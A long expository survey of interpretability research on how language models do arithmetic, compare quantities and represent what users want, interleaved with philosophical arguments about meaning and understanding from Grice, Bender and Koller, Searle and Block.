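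To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 100, place 36 at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°. The angles add up to 342°, which is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error could change the answer. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. The two numbers are at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of every number ending in 5. The first circle gives the approximate size and the second gives the last digit, much like the two paths in Claude.

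To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran it on a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal vector for that number with either the vector from the original sum or a simplified version of it. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. The table gives the result at the best layer.

| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
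| The original vector | 8.34 |
| The helix, fitted with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the size term | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the nine directions of greatest variation, even though no other nine directions capture more of the vectors' variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. At the final token, the vectors also fit a helix for the sum. In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build that helix, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

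But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns two helices into one. They suggest that this step uses the trigonometric rule for adding angles. Finding a helix for the sum doesn't establish this, because a network using the pizza algorithm would also end up with a representation of the sum. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so the models' representation of numbers may include something the helix misses.

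### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how both descriptions can fit. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It also represents months on a circle, so it could instead reach February by moving six places round from August, much as small networks trained on clock sums do.

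To show this, the researchers took internal values from the question about August and inserted them into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14. It gave the expected sum in more than 60% of such tests, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers, which wouldn't happen if the model had already been counting in twelves.

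The method also located one source of mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, its internal sum was still right in 63% of tests. In those tests, the mistake came in converting a number like 30 to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. One of these neurons examined alone looks like a heuristic that responds to certain sums, but together they carry out a general method of addition.

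Using addition to work out months takes more steps than moving around a circle of twelve. Adhikari suggested that GPT-2 small's circuit is longer than necessary because the model built it from parts that serve other tasks. Llama's use of addition for months is a clearer example of shared parts, although we would need training checkpoints to show that it learned addition first.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

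Sometimes the rules of thumb don't add up to a reliable method. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. For numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ with units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, the right answer depends on the sign of

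$$\log\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log\frac{s_1}{s_2} .$$

Here that is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Accuracy was high when this margin was large and fell sharply near zero. We can't identify the method from this alone, because a model that converted both lengths to metres with some error would also be less accurate on close cases.

The researchers therefore tested which facts about a question best predict how strongly the model prefers one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in that preference that each set of facts explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" means the lengths differ by a factor of at most about 1.6.

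| Facts used to predict the preference | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Among close questions, the margin hardly varies, so it couldn't explain much of the model's preference, but the two crude cues explained most of it. These cues aren't enough to answer correctly. They are the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", since the larger number goes with the smaller unit in both, but the right answers differ.

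Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to take the difference between the numbers from one question and the difference between the units from another, and insert both into a third. The answer followed this combination more reliably than it followed the two lengths on a common scale, which supports the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately. The evidence that the model's method is crude comes from the predictions in the table. This experiment doesn't show that, because adding the two exact differences always gives the right answer. The researchers also caution that they haven't ruled out other explanations or identified the full circuit.

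### Rough parts and exact wholes

Part of the disagreement is over what "heuristic" means. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By that definition, both of Claude's paths for addition are heuristics, since neither an approximate size nor a last digit is enough to identify a sum, though the two together can identify it exactly. Nikankin and colleagues call single neurons heuristics based on the pattern of inputs each responds to, and we can infer little from that about what the neurons achieve together.

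In the earlier example of 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. A third neuron for results between 140 and 165 would leave only 158. A model with enough such neurons would get every subtraction in its range right, provided each neuron responded whenever it should. McCracken and colleagues described small networks in the same way, with each frequency narrowing down the answer. A network could then be made up of a "bag of heuristics" and still carry out an algorithm as a whole.

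That suggests that algorithm and heuristic differ mainly in degree, by how many inputs the combined procedure handles correctly. School addition works for numbers of any length. The neurons in Llama3-8B handle a few hundred or thousand values and sometimes fail within that range. The two cues for comparing lengths fail whenever they conflict and the lengths are close. Even the lookback has limits, which nobody has fully mapped because the main experiments involve only two characters and two drinks. This doesn't settle how any particular model does arithmetic, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account an open problem.

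Interventions alone can't measure this degree of generality. The patch that produced "beer" shows that the model passes on a label that later steps can use in a new story. The patch that combined numbers and units from different questions shows the same kind of flexibility in a model that often gets close comparisons wrong.

The different kinds of evidence agree best on how training combines parts. Training reuses attention heads in the name circuit and addition neurons in calculations with months. It can also leave a shortcut running beside a longer procedure, as in Claude's answer about Dallas. This fits the theoretical expectation that learning a shallow rule leaves less loss for a better one to remove. We can't predict from this which combination a new model will have. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods for explaining models have fallen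 behind what models can do. None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest now in use.

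## What would count as understanding what someone means

Interventions can show that a model uses a record of who filled which cup. Whether using such a record amounts to understanding someone depends on what understanding is, and philosophers and linguists disagree about that. Some of their arguments do not depend on what researchers find inside a model.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker means

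Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. Smoke means fire in the natural sense because it is evidence of fire, whatever anyone intends. Three rings on a bus's bell mean "the bus is full" in the nonnatural sense because people use them to say so.

The philosopher Paul Grice also distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." The sentence means only that he has not been convicted so far, but a speaker who said it would often mean that he had committed a crime and would probably be convicted.

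For Grice, what a speaker means depends on the speaker's intentions. Suppose Anne says "I know where the keys are", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. According to *Grice on Meaning*, a set of university notes, she must intend her listener to believe that she knows where the keys are, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief because of that recognition. If the keys jingled in her pocket by accident, the listener might learn the same fact, but Anne wouldn't have meant anything by it.

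Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), put a similar distinction into notation. Let $E$ be the set of expressions in a language, $S$ the set of conventional meanings and $I$ the set of communicative intents, which are the things people try to achieve by speaking. Then there are two relations to learn:

$$C \subseteq E \times S, \qquad M \subseteq E \times I .$$

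The relation $C$ pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, and $M$ pairs them with the intents they can convey. On this definition, understanding means working out the intent behind an expression. A listener does this by combining the conventional meaning with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning involves a French emperor, and the listener must infer that the photographer wants them to put a hand inside their coat.

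Choosing "Mary" in the name task only identifies who receives the drink. Nobody had a purpose in saying the sentences, because Wang and colleagues generated them from templates. Suppose instead that someone asks whether Mary has managed to give up alcohol, and a friend replies, "John gave her a drink at the store." The friend means that she probably hasn't. To work this out, a listener needs to know both who received the drink and why the friend mentioned it.

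GPT-2 small uses the repeated name more like smoke, which is a sign of fire, than like the bell, which someone rings to tell people something. The second "John" is evidence that the next name will be different, and training rewards the model for using that evidence whether or not any writer meant to provide it.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text, can't learn either relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

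The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A takes this for a sensible answer. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2 in 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

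Bender and Koller think an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly find new things to say. But a network can learn an algorithm instead. The name circuit doesn't need a stored answer for each pair of names, and the clock-face networks don't need one for each sum. With enough procedures like these, an octopus could fool A for much longer than it could with a table of memorised replies.

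This doesn't refute the definition of meaning. If meaning connects words with something outside language, even a very general procedure for finding the name that isn't repeated doesn't make that connection.

It is harder to say how much a system could learn about the world from form alone. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They think it would fail because the code doesn't contain the necessary information. They concede that some code comes with unit tests, which list inputs and expected outputs, and that a model equipped by its developers to interpret these tests could learn from them.

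That concession covers Jin and Rinard's robot programs, because each training text showed grids from before and after the program ran. But their model learned to use the grids even though nobody had equipped it to interpret them. So a model seems to need less help from developers than Bender and Koller required, but the experiment doesn't refute their claim about form alone.

Their argument also doesn't apply directly to most current chatbots, because it covers systems trained only to predict strings. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from richer data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, note that the field has largely moved beyond models trained only on text. Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' replies, and many models process images. The octopus is a reasonable analogy for GPT-2 small,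 but a much worse one for a chatbot trained in these ways.

### Following rules in a locked room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a broader argument that applies to any computer program, however it was trained. Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

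Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a story in Chinese, questions about it in Chinese, and a rulebook in English. He uses the rulebook to identify symbols by their shapes and choose which ones to hand back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story.

Searle's argument applies whether the room uses a lookup table or an algorithm. If Searle had a Chinese version of the sentence about Mary and John, along with the rule for removing the repeated name, he could follow the rule by comparing shapes, without learning that anyone gave anyone a drink. He anticipates this case and argues that purely formal principles can't be enough for understanding, because a person could follow them all without understanding anything. Finding an algorithm refutes only the idea that the room must contain a list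 of ready-made answers, and Searle's argument doesn't depend on that idea.

The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that one person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can answer that the memorised system is separate from the person's English. In Searle's view, this system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

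Searle's description of programs as only manipulating symbols leaves out much of what researchers have found inside language models. Some models, for example, keep track of which character in a story filled which container. But for Searle such records are just more symbols, so no discovery of this kind could count against his argument. If he is right, no program understands anything, so his argument can't help anyone decide whether one model grasps a request better than another.

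### A speaker who looks everything up

The inner procedure matters much more in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues that two systems could behave identically, whatever anyone said to them, even though one is intelligent and the other isn't. The difference would lie in how they process information. His example of the unintelligent system, which philosophers call Blockhead, holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table.

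Block thinks a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and trade with us. If psychologists then found that Martian minds used quite different mechanisms from ours, it would be chauvinism to conclude that Martians weren't intelligent. By the same reasoning, we can't conclude that a model isn't intelligent just because it adds numbers by rotating them around circles.

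Block's argument gives researchers a reason to look inside models, since behaviour alone can't rule out a lookup table. Finding an algorithm there challenges the claim, which isn't Block's, that language models are approximately Blockheads. The finding is consistent with Block's own conclusion that more than behaviour matters, and it is relevant only if that conclusion is true.

Ruling out a table still doesn't establish understanding, because a procedure can work on new input and have nothing to do with what the person is trying to say. Block also discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If a message contained "father", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also turned "you" into "I" and "me" into "you" in sentences it had never received before. The program fooled people in short conversations, but Block considers it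 totally without intelligence.

### Three tiers of understanding

We can understand how a mechanism works without knowing what its parts represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a model's activity, from its content, which is what it represents. In GPT-2 small, patching has identified a vehicle for the mark on the second "John". Its content could be "this token has appeared before" or "this person is the giver". The experiments favour something close to the first, because the circuit works the same way when nobody gives anything.

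Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the most detailed case that a model's internal mechanisms can justify saying it understands. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It responds most strongly only when that bridge is present, so it isn't a general detector of bridges or landmarks. It also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann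 and Queloz want all three kinds of evidence: that the feature responds to the thing in its various forms, that it is specific to that thing, and that the model uses it.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. Each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a square. The researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

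Probes could read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal values, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered those values as if a disc had changed colour, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This challenges Bender and Koller more strongly than the robot programs do, because the training data contained only moves. But the rules of Othello make moves much more informative about the board than English sentences are about the world. Near the end of a game, the model also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on simple rules of thumb.

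Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the network that learned to add on a clock face. An induction head works on any tokens, but they don't count it as principled because it completes patterns without connecting facts. They list the name circuit as one found in real language models but don't analyse it. By their standard, the name circuit seems closer to the induction head, since it excludes a repeated name without connecting facts.

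None of these tiers requires a model to recognise what a speaker wants. A system could have the concepts, know the state of the board and have worked out the rules of Othello, yet not realise that a user who asks for a weak move wants to let a child win. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that respond to jokes and to requests for summaries, which are closer to what a speaker intends. To show that such features represent a speaker's purpose, researchers would need to hold them to the same standards of specificity and use as the bridge feature.

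### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz caution that models run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel, from memorised passages to general circuits, which together produce the output with little central control. When a person handles a task well, we can usually assume they understand it to some extent, but a model's success might come from many shortcuts.

A model can contain a good mechanism and still produce an answer that depends more on a worse one. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logic of arguments. But models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. Similarly, a model could represent what a user wants but base its reply on a few prominent words.

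People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that models have some forms of understanding, but that these don't justify the kind of trust we place in a person who understands.

### Whether modelling language needs anything more

On a usage-based view, people learn a language from the patterns in how others use it, and some researchers think a model needs only those patterns to learn it too. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) defends a strong version of this view, based on the work of the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this account, the frequency of words and patterns organises language, and most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model needs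 to learn how it relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words.

Mańczak accepted that a few words can't get their meaning from other words, because definitions would then be circular. But Borchmann thinks it is misguided to demand that a model connect its words to the world, and calls the question of human-like understanding irrelevant, just as we use a calculator without asking whether it truly understands "1 + 2".

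The comparison leaves out how users decide what to ask for. A person who types "1 + 2" into a calculator has already decided which calculation will help, but people often leave that step to a chatbot, by describing a problem vaguely or asking for something that won't solve it. Bender and Koller similarly take "use" in the slogan "meaning is use" to refer to people conveying their intents to one another, which is more than the distribution of words in a collection of text.

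In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) has a broader idea of use. Lupyan argues that whether models know a language depends on what they can do with it, including inferring people's mental states from what they say. Models shouldn't have to draw a linguist's parse trees, since a competent five-year-old can't draw them either. On this view, recovering a speaker's purpose is part of using language well, so nobody can set the question aside. Lupyan also observes that models trained only to predict text make poor conversationalists despite all they have learned about language and the world.

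Lupyan was commenting on an article by Futrell and Mahowald about what linguists can learn from language models. In one sceptical reply, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue that models analyse "flattened" strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They also cite experiments in which models learned English written backwards as easily as ordinary English, although no human language works like that.

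In their 2026 response to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. They point out that children learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds. Othello-GPT supports their argument, since it was trained on moves and represented a board. On impossible languages, they cite an experiment they ran with several colleagues, in which every artificial variant was harder for models to learn than English. They add that people in another experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues dispute that the experiment with models shows a preference for human languages.

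This part of the exchange is mostly about sentence structure, which helps determine what a sentence says. Proving either side right would not settle whether models recover what a speaker means. Other commentators objected that language models learn without interacting with anyone, and Futrell and Mahowald largely agree. They accept that simple next-word predictors may have no communicative goals, and expect training through feedback and practical tasks to help. But having a goal is a different ability from recognising someone else's, so researchers would need to test for that recognition separately.

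### Tests for understanding a user

Bender and Koller's definition suggests what to test, even for someone who rejects their conclusion. $M$ pairs expressions with intents, and the pairing isn't one to one. A system that gets from expressions to intents should therefore pass four tests:

- It recovers the same purpose from different wordings.
- It recovers different purposes from the same wording when the situation differs.
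- It infers purposes that the speaker hasn't stated.
- Its reply depends on the purpose it has recovered.

Each test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. A system that assigns every message the same purpose passes the test with different wordings, and one that reacts to any change of situation may pass the test with the same wording. Researchers can combine them, as in this invented example about a user who pastes in an email:

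| Message | User is still learning English | User is refusing a request from their boss |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this look OK?" | Correct the English | Check the tone |
| "Anything to fix before I send it?" | Correct the English | Check the tone |
| "Can you get this under 100 words?" | Shorten it | Shorten it |

A system that considers only the wording or only the situation can get at most four of the six right. Getting all six requires both. Even a system that gets all six could have memorised that language learners want corrections, so researchers would need to test it on new situations as well as new wordings.

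A test of whether a system understands a speaker's unstated purpose needs remarks whose literal content suggests the wrong answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time, which suggests there is little else to praise. A good test would also include the same remark as an answer to "Is she punctual?", where it doesn't suggest that. A system that had merely learned to treat praise for punctuality as an insult would get that case wrong.

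This test covers only purposes that the speaker intends the listener to recognise, because Grice's definition requires that intention. A fraudster who asks innocent-sounding questions also has a purpose, and a model may need to detect it. But the fraudster is trying to hide that purpose, so detecting it is more like inferring a fire from smoke than understanding what someone meant.

The last test depends most on studying mechanisms, because a model might describe a user's purpose correctly when asked and ignore it when writing a reply, just as Claude described carrying the 1 but added in another way. Researchers could look for internal values that differ between the language learner's conversation and the reluctant employee's, then patch the employee's values into the learner's conversation while keeping the email and the question the same. If those values carry the purpose, the reply should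 change from correcting grammar to softening the refusal, and the same patch should work with new wordings and new emails.

The mechanism should also explain the model's misunderstandings. If the mechanism always identifies the right purpose, even when the model gets it wrong, it has the same fault as the name circuits that output "Mary" when GPT-2 small output "John".

A model that passed all four tests would meet Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, at least for the purposes tested. It wouldn't answer Searle's objection that a person could, in principle, carry out every step by hand without understanding what was said.

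## Evidence on whether models recover and act on what users mean

Someone who shows a chatbot their work may want congratulations or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used this contrast to test whether models represent what the user wants and whether their replies follow it. The study covers several abilities that understanding a user would require, including recognizing the same wish in different wordings, inferring unstated wishes and replying accordingly.

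### A birdhouse that works now

Kwon wrote pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender wants recognition and begins, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The other wants criticism and begins, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Kwon made 120 messages, using 60 objects and eight openings for each wish.

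Kwon recorded the model's internal values just before it replied to each message, then trained a linear probe on those values to tell the two wishes apart. The training messages used seven pairs of openings, and the test messages used the eighth. A classifier that only counted words, tested the same way, was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. It also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 99% in one with 32 billion.

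Next-token training seems to be enough to produce this information. Kwon repeated the test on the base versions of two models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the probe was right 99% of the time in both.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though. These senders nearly state their wishes, so the probe may be detecting only what the opening sentence says. A word counter treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, so it fails on a new opening even when it means much the same as an old one. The 120 messages also have only 16 different openings.

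### Wishes the sender doesn't state

Kwon therefore wrote messages in which the sender only implies the wish. "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the sender wants appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" suggests scrutiny. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time in the six smaller models and 93% in the largest. Counting words still gave 65% accuracy, because messages about presents and portfolios use different vocabulary.

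A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might have detected warmth rather than the wish. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both wishes. Kwon trained a probe on only the warm messages, so warmth couldn't help it tell the wishes apart, and tested it on the neutral ones. The probe was right on 83% of the neutral messages in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence against the warmth explanation in Qwen but rather weak evidence against it in Llama.

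In the messages with stated wishes, only the senders who want criticism ask for anything, so the probe could also have been detecting requests. Kwon rewrote the other openings as requests too, for example "please just celebrate this with me". At its best layer, the probe was still right at least 95% of the time in all four models tested, compared with 69% for counting words.

The results are weaker on whether people who describe a difficulty want sympathy or a solution. When people only implied which they wanted, the probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for counting words.

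### Feedback that nobody asked for

The models often ignored the wish for recognition. Kwon counted a reply as honouring it if the reply acknowledged what the person had made without offering feedback. The table gives the percentage of 60 such messages for which each model honoured the wish, first without steering and then with it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model writes.

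| Model | Normal replies | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The probe was right every time in all six models, so the three low-scoring models contained the information but often didn't act on it. Size doesn't fully explain which models did well, since Mistral-7B acted on more of these messages than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

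This is a mild kind of failure. Kwon counts a polite offer of feedback against a model as much as an uninvited list of faults. One such reply reads "That sounds exciting!", followed by an offer of "any feedback or guidance you need". Kwon doesn't claim that a good reader would never mention a flaw. The automatic scoring seems sound, because it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of replies.

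Plain instructions can close most of the gap. A prompt that spelled out the intent raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65% to 93%. Telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%, apparently because this encouraged the model to help.

### A direction that changes the reply

To steer the models, Kwon first took the difference between the average internal values for the two wishes at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe did best. Adding this difference tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Steering worked when Kwon instead used the direction that a probe at layer 30 uses to separate the wishes, having found that layer by trying different ones. Kwon changed both the layer and the way of choosing the direction, and didn't test which change mattered. The direction that alters the reply is therefore related to, but not the same as, the one that best reveals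 the wish.

Searching over layers can make a result look better than it is. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon chose the layer and steering strength using half of the objects and tested them on the other half. Steering still raised the score from 70% to 100% for Qwen and from 53% to 87% for Llama. Kwon didn't run this check on the other four models.

Any strong push might disturb the replies, so Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size. Kwon measured how many more of 24 replies contained feedback when steering towards criticism than when steering towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 for the learned direction and at most 13 for a random one. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 16 for the learned direction and at most 15 for a random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned direction tied with the best random direction on short replies but did clearly better on longer ones.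 For sympathy and solutions, some random directions had more effect than the learned one, so Kwon doesn't claim that steering worked there.

Steering also made the models less likely to give criticism that people had asked for. When messages asked for evaluation, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B.

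Kwon argues that the direction represents the sender's wish and isn't just a switch for feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the replies themselves. That is weak evidence, since almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The loss of criticism doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because a model would stop criticising whether its record of the wish had changed to "wants recognition" or its feedback had been switched off. Separating them would require a pair of wishes that call for replies that differ in several ways at once.

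It is also unclear where the model fails to use the information. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfectly accurate at layer 24, but steering had a clear effect only from layer 28. This fits Kwon's view that the model works out the wish some layers before using it. But the same delay might appear for information a model does act on, and Kwon had no such case for comparison. Disabling late attention heads one at a time improved at most one reply in sixteen, and disabling an early head helped just as much.

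### The same request in other words

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measured how much a model's answers depend on what someone asks for and how much on the wording. They started with 24 templates for questions asking for a numerical estimate on subjects such as transport, nutrition and personal finance. They made 12 requests from each template by changing details, such as the income in a question about tax. They then reworded the requests by translating them through a series of languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models gave nearly 1.8 million answers.

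If $v$ is the answer, $I$ the request and $p$ its wording, the variance of the answers splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{request}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p\mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{remaining variation}} .$$

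Suppose a model estimates how long it takes to drive 300 miles and 600 miles, and each question is worded two ways. Its answers average 5 hours with one wording and 6 with the other for the shorter drive, and 10 and 11 for the longer one. Repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 7.5. The request, meaning which distance the user asks about, accounts for 83% of the total (6.25). The wording accounts for 3% (0.25), and variation between answers to the same prompt accounts for the remaining 13% (1).

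In the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the request accounted for about 20% of the variance. In the three larger models it accounted for about 50%, with similar results for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the small models misunderstood the request, because their answers varied a great deal even when the prompt stayed the same.

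This method doesn't check whether the answers are right, so a model that misread every version of a question in the same way would still look consistent. The requests also differ in explicit details, such as an income. The method measures how well a model follows the explicit content of a request when the wording changes, and a model could do well without inferring an unstated purpose.

### Offers, insults and apologies

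*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can identify unstated meaning. It keeps a question the same, changes the situation and offers five possible implications to choose from. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

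On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, and people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 did best, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 scored 62%, the same as the older GPT-4o.

Arai and Ren selected items in a way that widens this gap. They chose hard items partly because models and people had disagreed about them. They also kept only items on which at least four of five people gave the same answer, which favours the human score. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82% with the best prompts.

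Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a situation. They inferred hostility where people saw kindness, or based a whole explanation on one detail, such as a parent's sheepish expression.

Other tests show a much smaller gap, which targeted training can close. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models write their own practice questions about implied meaning. The models then learned to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The table gives percentages of correct answers for the 14-billion-parameter model.

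| Test | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega, on several kinds of implied meaning | 81.7 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig, on whether an indirect reply means yes or no | 82.7 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA, on what an indirect name refers to | 71.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The same training without the comparison of alternatives helped less on all three tests. Park and colleagues sorted the mistakes on PragMega and found that missed intentions had fallen from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15. Conclusions that the text didn't support were no less common, so the training made models less literal without reducing the over-interpretation that Arai and Ren describe.

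Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. But the scores show that a fairly small model can match people on some established tests of implied meaning.

### What models infer about the person asking

What someone means often depends on who they are. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may assume they are French and give the rate for the euro. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a paper from the AI research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to read such assumptions from the internal values of two Llama models.

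A model can be wrong about a user and still act on its mistake, so Choi and colleagues needed to know what the model had assumed as well as what was true. They added a question whose answer would reveal the assumption, such as a request for a made-up biography of the user. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that answers questions in English about the original's internal values. On real conversations with the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's assumption 73%. Asking the model directly gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time.

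Researchers could sometimes read a model's assumption about the user without being able to change it. When the decoder used only one middle layer, they could adjust the model's internal values until the decoder reported a different user, but the model's behaviour didn't change. When the decoder used every layer, the behaviour changed too. Kwon similarly found that the probe performed best at one layer while steering worked at another.

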